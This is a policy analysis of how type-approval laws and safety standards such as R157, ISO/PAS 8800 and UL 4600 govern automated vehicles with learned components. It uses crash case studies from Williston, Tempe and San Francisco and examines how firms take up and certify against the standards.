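By the time ISO published requirements for learned components in December 2024, the United Nations, Germany, the European Union and Britain had all adopted rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The United States had been collecting reports of crashes involving such vehicles since 2021. Most of these rules rely on type approval, in which a government authority permits the sale of a vehicle type that meets set rules. The authority has to approve or refuse each application whether or not a suitable standard exists. Lawmakers therefore had authorities audit the manufacturer, test the vehicle in difficult traffic, compare it with a careful human driver and follow up problems after sale.

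### The lane-keeping rules of 2020

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157) covers level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads until the driver takes over. The United Nations treaty record (2020) dates it to 24 June 2020. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. GlobalAutoRegs' online archive page *UN R157* gives the original speed limit as 60 km/h, so the first approved systems were useful mainly in traffic jams. The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while coming to a safe stop when the driver doesn't respond.

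R157 forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations it also sets numerical limits. One concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle keeps its speed, has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, and

*T* > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *v* is the closing speed in metres per second and *T* is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by *v*. Both are measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Multiplying both sides of the condition by *v* gives a minimum gap of *v*²/12 + 0.35*v* metres. The car closes 0.35*v* metres before it brakes, and *v*²/12 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared down to the other vehicle's speed.

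| Automated car | Other vehicle | Closing speed | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 5.6 m/s | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 110 km/h | 5.6 m/s | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 13.9 m/s | 1.51 s | 21 m |

A collision at any larger gap counts as a failure. The limit depends only on the difference in speed, so the first two rows match.

The calculation is the same for hand-written and learned software, but a weak detector can make a car fail. The car has 1.07 seconds between the first visible sideways movement and full braking, or about 32 frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. If the car in the first row needs another 0.35 seconds, about ten frames, it will hit the other vehicle while travelling about 17 km/h faster than it.

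Under R157, the approval authority chooses the exact speeds and distances for each track test. This matters because a manufacturer that knew them in advance could tune its learned detector to those few cases. In the pedestrian test, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h has to avoid hitting someone who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

### The competent and careful driver

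Numerical limits cannot cover every situation. Where they did not apply, the earlier text of R157, as reproduced by Lexploria, required the system to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. R157 now offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions such a person could prevent. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* also describes this purpose.

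One simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and a further 0.6 seconds to brake fully. This driver treats the situation as dangerous only when the time to collision is below two seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11 metres in the first row of the table. The other driver anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first. With R157's parameters and the same speeds, this driver would start slowing at a gap of about 42 metres.

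Researchers tried both models in simulations of 38 real near-crashes. One generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three. The other braked much earlier and may have been too cautious. The comparison favours the humans, since near-crashes exclude any case in which they crashed, but it still suggests that a regulator can't just look up what a careful driver would do.

### What R157 asks of manufacturers and auditors

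Track tests cover only a small part of the situations a car will meet, so R157 also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must show that it and its suppliers have working processes for design, testing, failure tracking and software release. It must also arrange periodic independent internal audits, monitor crashes after sale and report critical incidents to the authority. The authority spot-checks the safety argument for selected hazards and simulates a fault in at least one unit to see how the car reacts.

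The manufacturer must also show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This is stricter than requiring the system to be safer than the average driver. The hypothetical fleet that caused fewer serious crashes than human drivers but injured more pedestrians would meet the overall requirement but fail the one for scenarios involving pedestrians.

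R157 refers to ISO's safety standards mainly in its requirements for auditors, who must be competent in ISO 26262 and the SOTIF document, but manufacturers don't have to conform to either. It does adopt the idea behind SOTIF by covering hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection, under the name "operational safety". It lists three methods of hazard analysis as examples and lets manufacturers use similar ones. R157 does not mention UL 4600, which was published 12 weeks earlier.

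Laws and standards can also be updated on different schedules. For tests with a motorcycle, the 2023 text allows a dummy built to ISO CD 19206-5, which was only a committee draft at the time. For SOTIF, it still cites the 2019 PAS, which ISO had replaced with a full standard six months before the amended regulation entered into force.

R157 has one sentence on machine learning, which requires manufacturers to document data processing if they use "continuous learning algorithms". That sentence does not apply to a pedestrian detector that stops learning before sale, though other provisions cover such a detector indirectly. R157 defines software as digital data and instructions, which includes a network's weights, and it requires evidence of how the manufacturer arrived at the system's logic. An auditor could reasonably ask about training images on that basis, but R157 does not specify what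 those images must contain.

### Germany, the European Union and Britain

A German act of July 2021 allows level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas, not only on motorways. The vehicle must obey traffic law, avoid accidents and bring itself to a safe state when it reaches its limits. If harm is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh people by personal characteristics. A human technical supervisor must be available to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. The act requires the manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment, but it names no ISO or UL standard and has no separate test for machine learning. An ordinance added technical detail in 2022.

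The EU followed on 5 August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its audit provisions largely follow those of R157. Manufacturers choose their own criterion for acceptable risk, but the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets that figure, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,600 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's ten largest city fleets together, would have to drive day and night for almost a year. Few manufacturers could do this before approval, so in practice they have to support the figure with simulation, smaller trials and argument.

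Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at improving road safety overall. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents. Like the German act, it names no ISO or UL standard and doesn't single out machine learning. It leaves technical details to later rules, which can cite standards published after the act passed.

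### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, Canada and China. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some small light vehicles within the scope of Regulation No. 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

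GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global version, which will require manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, produce a safety case, and carry out monitoring after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. The safety case, central to UL's 2020 standard, is now part of international vehicle law.

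The careful driver remains the benchmark, but in a much looser form than in R157. Under draft wording recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no method counts as better than another. This avoids writing a doubtful driver model into law, but it also lets manufacturers compare their systems with different drivers, and the authority has to decide whether each choice is fair.

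The negotiators discussed AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 paper in which carmakers' and suppliers' associations proposed to clarify the draft's statement on the use of AI. But the main duties apply to the whole driving system, so a manufacturer has to justify an end-to-end network under the same headings as a hand-written planner.

### Self-certification in the United States

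American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a vehicle type before sale, but it can investigate defects and seek recalls. No federal standard yet includes a test of how well an automated system drives. In December 2020, NHTSA discussed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as possible parts of a federal framework, but did not require them.

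NHTSA's main source of information has been a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance. Before that, it learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. Under the order's latest version, it received reports of 517 crashes with automated systems and 787 with driver assistance between June and December 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). These counts are weak evidence of which technology is safer, because the two fleets differ in size and drive in different conditions. NHTSA's contacts with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. But the order sets no safety test, and it helps NHTSA find dangerous software only after the software is on the road.

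Most of the recent federal rulemaking removes obstacles for vehicles without manual controls. A 2022 final rule amended 13 standards, mainly on protecting occupants in a crash, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to exempt such vehicles from having a gear-position display, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and to adapt the rules on tyre labels and brakes. The brake proposal would end the requirement for a pedal in vehicles that only an automated system can drive, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, but none of these changes would establish whether that system detects pedestrians.

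NHTSA has also changed how it grants exemptions from the existing standards. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which worked badly for software that changes every few months. It can now issue an initial permission, perhaps limited to low speeds in a small area, and revise it as the system improves or problems appear.

NHTSA may follow with a rule on driving performance. It announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on one, and in June the United States voted for the UN's global regulation. Combining the two will be difficult because American law requires a safety standard to be objective, with test procedures that let a manufacturer check its own compliance. The UN regulation relies on a safety case, which someone must judge to be good enough, and under self-certification that would be the manufacturer. NHTSA could write fixed driving tests or require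 companies to have a safety case without judging its quality, but either would be weaker than an approval authority's review.

### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 sets legal requirements for training data, which R157 does not. They apply to AI that the act classes as high-risk, but not directly to AI safety components in vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Instead, the act amends the type-approval laws so that the Commission must take the act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy into account when it writes new rules for those components.

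A carmaker therefore doesn't have to put its pedestrian detector through a second approval under the AI Act. But the act's data requirements apply to the detector only once the Commission writes them into a vehicle regulation, and the phrase "take into account" gives the Commission considerable freedom over how much to include. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models may still apply to a laboratory that supplies a language model for use in a car.

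### Whether law waited for standards

The next table compares the dates of the laws with those of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO registered as a project in September 2021 and published in December 2024.

| Rule | Date | Relative to the project's registration | Relative to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| R157 | June 2020 | 15 months before | 54 months before |
| US crash-reporting order | June 2021 | 3 months before | 42 months before |
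| German act | July 2021 | 2 months before | 41 months before |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | August 2022 | 11 months after | 28 months before |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | May 2024 | 32 months after | 7 months before |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | June 2026 | 57 months after | 18 months after |

Five of the six laws came before any ISO requirements for learned components, so legislators did not need such requirements to act. They did use older standards. R157 could require auditors to know ISO 26262 and SOTIF only because both documents existed by 2019. R157 also limited risk by starting with slow traffic on roads closed to pedestrians.

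The 2026 rules fit better with the idea of waiting for standards, since they came after ISO/PAS 8800. But Canada's representative traced the work back about a decade, to a time when ISO had no project on AI in cars. The need to negotiate common rules for so many countries could alone explain why they took so long, and nothing in the summary of the rules depends on ISO/PAS 8800.

It is harder to show that the laws prompted the standards. ISO did have regulators in mind. According to minutes kept by GlobalAutoRegs, an ISO expert told the UN working party how the draft SOTIF standard could support rules on automated vehicles. But work on SOTIF had begun years before R157. ISO/PAS 8800 came later, and demand from regulators may have helped to start it, since approval authorities lacked a basis for auditing AI. The documented plan for the project, though, was to build on ISO's own earlier texts.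 ISO registered the project only two months after the German act, too soon for the act to explain it. The dates are compatible with some influence from R157, but they fit equally well with regulators and standards writers responding to the same cars.

UN officials have also suggested that the law was ahead of the technology. In The Star's *UN* (2024), the working party's secretary, François Guichard, compared the rules on automated driving to those for electric vehicles, which he said were ready before the cars reached the market. His comparison may be fair for countries where nobody could yet ride in a driverless car. But in Phoenix, Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public more than three and a half years earlier, and the UN's general rules would not arrive for another two years.

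### How authorities judge learned software

The legal texts specify which documents a manufacturer must show, but not how strictly an authority must assess them. Two authorities could both follow R157 when assessing the same detector, yet one might ask for an analysis of the training images while the other might accept good test-track results.

Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval under R157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which at first worked at up to 60 km/h. A carmaker could therefore satisfy the regulation three years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. It is much less clear how the authority assessed the car's learned perception. R157's standard approval form has entries for the top speed, the sensors and the software version, but none for training data. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis, which the authority can inspect but the public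 can't.

One authority's judgement can also affect other countries, because the other parties to the agreement accept its approvals. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in the new UN regulation would also apply to authorities that receive approvals, and the British representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant them. A country that accepts a car with a learned driving policy may therefore depend on a foreign authority's judgement of a safety case that its own experts have never assessed.

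## Whether crashes sped up the standards

The talks that led to UL 4600 began 39 days after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This timing seems to fit the common belief that safety standards follow disasters, but a standard that follows a crash might have appeared without it.

If a crash led to a new standards project, the project's records should begin after the crash, and ideally the proposal would mention it. If a crash sped up a project already under way, the committee should have brought a deadline forward or finished unusually early. The standard's text might also cite the crash, which would be better evidence of the crash's influence than covering a similar problem. A committee member's account could explain what the crash changed.

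### Williston, May 2016

On 7 May 2016 a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, into the path of a Tesla Model S. The Tesla's driver was using Autopilot, a driver assistance feature, to hold the car's lane and speed. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, killing the driver. It also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither activated.

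The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the lorry driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver relied too much on the automation and did not react. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

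The NTSB sent recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA, two trade associations and six makers of cars with level 2 features. None went to a standards body. One recommendation was for carmakers to stop drivers from activating automated features in situations they weren't designed for, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* (2017). The car that crashed had the generation of Autopilot that brought deep networks to customers, but none of the NTSB report's five main safety issues concerned how to train such networks. The report would have given a standards committee more reason to work on driver monitoring than on training data.

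### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show.

The system first detected the woman from about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

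| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
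| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it had little evidence that the woman was moving sideways. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along that lane.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to increase braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the software to withhold emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits, so the software sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The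 car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits, which left 0.4 seconds for processing, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, only 22 metres remained. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

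The system reported no sensor or system failure, so its errors were the kind SOTIF covers. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving and, a few months before the crash, had cut the crew from two operators to one.

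The recommendations mostly concerned permission to test:

- NHTSA should require safety self-assessment reports from companies testing on public roads, and evaluate them. At the time 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.
- Arizona should require applications for testing and have experts review them.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
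- Uber should finish introducing a safety management system.

Again, no standards body received a recommendation. The report mentions UL 4600, then awaiting approval, but notes that it was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing. SAE had published guidelines for road tests in March 2015, three years before the Tempe crash. They included advice on one of the main problems at Tempe, the training and supervision of operators, but Arizona didn't require companies to follow it.

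### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the software did from reports that Cruise commissioned. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking immediately would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

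The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do to reduce the risk of another crash. It dragged her at up to 7.7 mph until the software detected wheel slip and stopped the car. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again.

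Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stranded in the next lane was already a warning sign. His criticism is convincing because the car could have slowed down near her without predicting where the Nissan would throw her. The dragging is even harder to excuse, since by then the car only had to stay where it was.

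Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering practice from their scope, so they are less useful to a standards committee than the NTSB's reports. Koopman addressed his own lessons to Cruise and other developers. He wrote that after a crash, a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again.

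### The crash dates beside the project dates

| Document | Work began | Published | Crashes before work began | Crashes during the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition | January 2015 | December 2018 | None | Williston, Tempe |
| ISO's first SOTIF document | 2015 or later | January 2019 | Possibly Williston | Tempe, and possibly Williston |
| UL 4600, first edition | After 26 April 2018 | April 2020 | Williston, Tempe | None |
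| ISO/PAS 8800 | September 2021 | December 2024 | Williston, Tempe | San Francisco |

Only UL 4600 began soon after one of the crashes. Mobility Engineering mentions the Tempe crash in describing the event where the talks began, but does not report that anyone proposed a standard because of it. Such events are often planned weeks ahead, so Underwriters Laboratories may have invited Mike Wagner to speak before the crash. The expertise certainly predated the crash. Koopman told a congressional subcommittee in July 2023 that he had worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon for more than 25 years (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

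The contents of UL 4600 also don't closely match the concerns raised by the Tempe crash. In its press release for the first edition, UL Standards & Engagement says that the standard doesn't cover road testing, which was the NTSB's main concern. The timing still makes it plausible that the crash made people more willing to discuss a standard. But the March 2019 draft came eight months before the NTSB's final report, so its writers could have used only earlier information about the crash.

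Work on SOTIF almost certainly began before the Tempe crash. ISO published its first document on the subject only ten months after the crash, and the last stages of ISO/PAS 8800 alone took nearly that long. It is uncertain whether the work also began before the Williston crash, because the 32 months between that crash and publication would have been enough for a fairly quick project.

There is little evidence that the crashes sped up work already under way. The Williston and Tempe crashes both happened while ISO was revising ISO 26262, yet the second edition came out later than forecast. The evidence for a speed-up is stronger for ISO/PAS 8800, because the San Francisco crash happened during drafting and ISO published the document before its listed due date. But a generous due date could also explain the early publication. ISO registered that project more than five years after the Williston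 crash and almost three and a half years after the Tempe crash, so neither led to a prompt start.

UL published the third edition of UL 4600, which includes duties for dealing with a vehicle after a crash, more than six months before the San Francisco crash. Had UL published it seven months after the crash, those duties would have looked like a response, so similar contents alone don't establish that a crash prompted a standard. As of late August 2026, almost three years after the crash, the catalogues still listed no later edition.

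### Faster responses

Regulators and companies reacted much sooner than standards bodies:

| Response | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| Uber stopped its road tests everywhere | 1 day |
| Arizona suspended Uber's automated tests | 8 days |
| California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| Cruise reported a recall of 950 vehicles | 31 days |
| NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Tesla | 52 days |
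| Pennsylvania published testing guidance after Tempe | About 4 months |
| Uber resumed testing with revised software | 9 months |
| UL 4600 appeared in draft | 12 months after Tempe |
| Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 | 24 months after Tempe |

There is evidence that a crash influenced Pennsylvania's guidance on automated vehicles, but no similar evidence for the standards. The state's task force on automated vehicles had existed since 2016, before the Tempe crash, but members told the NTSB that the circumstances of the crash and the way Uber had tested significantly influenced the July 2018 guidance.

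Most of the other responses affected only one company. California's vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning, according to Cruise, so the suspension was a response to its conduct after the crash as well as to the crash itself. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive later resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. By 5 January 2024, Cruise had also offered to settle a case before the state's utilities regulator, according to its own filing (Cruise, 2024).

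Investigations of the product itself did not always get past the preliminary stage. NHTSA closed its investigation of 43,781 Tesla cars at that stage. A quick suspension did not necessarily lead to a general rule either. Arizona stopped Uber's tests within eight days of the crash, but 20 months later the NTSB criticised the state for still having no process to review companies' applications to test.

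NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order 39 months after the Tempe crash, and after UL 4600 was published, so the order was not an especially fast response. Once companies had such reporting duties, information could reach the agency within a day, but it was not always complete. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its one-day and ten-day reports and included it only in its 30-day report.

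Uber made the most relevant technical changes. Its revised software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber ran this test itself on a case it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

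UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 4600 Plays Key Role in Uber's Safety Culture* relays a claim that the standard helped Uber reform itself after the crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, three months before the first draft of UL 4600, so the standard cannot explain the changes Uber had made by then. It may have helped later.

### Why three crashes cannot settle the question

Only 39 days separate the Tempe crash from the talks on UL 4600, but this gap is hard to interpret because nobody chose the crash and the standard before seeing the dates. The 39-day periods after the three crashes add up to 117 days, about 3.7% of the time between the Williston crash and the publication of ISO/PAS 8800. If ten milestones, such as project starts, drafts and publications, fell at random in that time, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one falling within 39 days after a crash. Adding more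 crashes or milestones would raise that chance.

Crashes and standards may also share a cause. As companies put more automated cars on the road, crashes become more likely, and developers, insurers and regulators want standards more. Standards would then tend to follow crashes even if the crashes had no influence on the committees.

A better study would compare standards projects on hazards that had caused a well-known crash with projects on similar hazards that had not. It would have to include crashes after which no project started, because those are easy to forget. It could also compare countries, perhaps including China, where a Xiaomi car was in a widely reported crash in 2025.

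Committee records could reveal more about individual cases. For UL 4600, the invitation to Wagner would show whether Underwriters Laboratories planned his talk before 18 March 2018, and notes of the later conversations might show whether anyone raised the crash. Comparing the drafts from before and after the NTSB's November 2019 report could identify requirements that the panel added in response. For ISO/PAS 8800, the most useful records would be the national bodies' comments on the committee draft and any decisions to change the schedule after October 2023. Researchers would also need to interview the members, because an influence that everyone took for granted might not appear in the records.

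## Who uses the standards after publication

None of the project dates shows when a carmaker changed the way it trains a pedestrian detector. Firms claim to use a standard in several ways, and some of these claims are much better evidence than others:

- Mention: the firm names the standard in a report or presentation.
- Following: the firm says that its engineers work to the standard, but outsiders can't check.
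- Assessment: the firm reports that someone, perhaps an employee, has compared its work with the requirements.
- Certificate: an outside body confirms conformity in writing, though sometimes only for a small part of the firm's work.
- Obligation: a contract or law requires conformity, so the firm can lose a sale or an approval without it.

These grades rank the evidence that a firm uses a standard, not the safety of its cars.

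### What engineers report

The largest recent surveys come from Perforce, a company that sells tools for checking code and so benefits when developers worry about compliance. Its latest survey drew 466 anonymous responses between 17 September and 5 December 2025, according to the Japanese edition, Perforce's *自動車ソフトウェア開発の現状調査レポート 2026* (2026). Most respondents still had to comply with ISO 26262. Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) gives the reasons of those who had to comply with each standard, with the change in percentage points since the previous year:

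| Reason | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| A customer requires it | 52% (up 12) | 48% (up 16) |
| The market requires it | 32% (down 13) | 35% (down 15) |
| The firm itself requires it | 13% (down 1) | 15% (down 3) |

Contracts are therefore the most common reason for using either standard. Suppliers cited customers more often, while carmakers cited the market.

Most respondents to Perforce's survey said that ISO 21448 (SOTIF) was not part of their development process, which Perforce calls a shift from the year before. The survey probably reached different people this time, because a firm that has built SOTIF into its hazard analysis has little reason to remove it within a year. Perforce itself suggests that more of its respondents worked on infotainment than on braking, and people who program music players don't need SOTIF. The result is weak evidence about whether teams that build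 pedestrian detectors use the standard.

The figures for ISO/PAS 8800 are even harder to interpret. ITS Digest's *Code Quality and Safety Drive AI Vehicle Development* reports that 71% of respondents were "adopting" the draft. This figure almost certainly comes from Perforce's 2025 survey, which more than 650 people answered in the last quarter of 2024 (Rasti, 2025, *2025 State of Automotive Software Development*). ISO published the document on 13 December, so for most of that quarter respondents could at best have been working from a draft, and many may have meant only that they planned to use it. A year later, Perforce (2026) reported less interest in adopting ISO/PAS 8800, although 71% of respondents now used AI in product design and 45% also put it in the product.

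Interview studies give more detail about engineers' difficulties but can't show how many firms use a standard. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes 2008 interviews with ten engineers at three Swedish automotive companies. The interviewers concluded that the industry needed safety cases, which ISO 26262 required three years later. In *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), researchers were still asking Swedish developers how a trained model could become part of a safety case. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) is also based on ten interviews, including one with a functional safety manager. Both 2023 studies were published before ISO/PAS 8800, so they can't measure its uptake. Perforce's chapter on compliance gives no figures for UL 4600.

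### What the certificates cover

The earliest announcement of an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate is dated 30 April 2025, four and a half months after publication. The inspection company DEKRA awarded the certificate to a safety technology firm for its development process, according to the firm's press release (MUNIK, 2025).

Geely followed on 24 June, according to MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification*, which says the certificate covers the company's "road vehicle safety and AI systems". *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), by the certifier SGS, describes a narrower scope, stating that the auditors confirmed Geely's "newly established safety process architecture". The process is so new that Geely may not yet have produced a car with it.

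In March 2026 the same certifier approved a product for the first time, a block of circuitry from the chip design company Synopsys. The block encrypts, decrypts and authenticates data travelling between a car's sensors and computers, according to SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026). This matters for safety because a detector can't use a camera image that arrives late or corrupted. But the block doesn't recognise anything itself, so the certificate doesn't show that any trained component meets the requirements for data. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) lists a safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report among the documents buyers receive with the block.

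TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate on 27 August 2026, for the management processes of Dongfeng's product development and research centre. The car brand Omoda & Jaecoo also holds one, and another for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. Gazzetta.gr's *Η OMODA & JAECOO αποκτά δύο κορυφαίες διεθνείς πιστοποιήσεις Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* presents the two certificates as a guarantee to drivers that driver assistance, voice control and language models are fully verified, but an audit of how a company develops AI can't guarantee that.

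None of these five certificates covers a complete vehicle function that relies on learned perception. Mobileye came closer on 22 October 2026, when it received a certificate for automatic emergency braking from the testing company TÜV SÜD under the older SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. But Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) specifies that the audit confirmed the development process, and the standard's provisions on training are only advice. The certificate came more than 16 years after Volvo began selling a car with Mobileye's pedestrian detection.

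### What operators publish

There is much less public evidence of who uses UL 4600, because developers can keep the whole assessment in-house. A lack of announcements is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

Operators of driverless vehicles publish accounts of their safety work. Waymo described its safety framework in October 2020, citing ISO 26262 as one influence on its methods, and published a paper in 2023 on how it builds a safety case. Aurora, which had a seat on the panel that approved UL 4600, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. In 2025 it announced that it had completed the case for driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston. These publications show how the companies organise their arguments, but they don't contain enough of the evidence for an outsider to check, for example, how often a detector misses a pedestrian in rain.

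Tesla's regular safety reports mainly give the distance driven between crashes, with and without driver assistance. These figures measure results on the road, which no process certificate does. But drivers use assistance more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison makes the software look safer than it is. The figures also can't show whether Tesla follows any of the four standards.

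The next table gives the strongest claim the evidence above supports for each firm. It also includes NVIDIA, which runs a laboratory that inspects how other firms use its products, and EasyMile, which makes driverless shuttles.

| Firm | Grade | Standard | What the claim concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | None | None | Crash rates | Since 2018 |
| Aurora | None established | None | Outline of a safety case | 2021 |
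| Waymo | Mention | ISO 26262 | Safety methods | October 2020 |
| NVIDIA | Mention | ISO/PAS 8800 | Basis for inspecting AI in partners' products | January 2025 |
| EasyMile | Certificate | ISO 26262 | Management process | Undated |
| MUNIK | Certificate | ISO/PAS 8800 | Development process | April 2025 |
| Geely | Certificate | ISO/PAS 8800 | Development process | June 2025 |
| Synopsys | Certificate | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data-encryption block | March 2026 |
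| Dongfeng | Certificate | ISO/PAS 8800 | Management processes | August 2026 |
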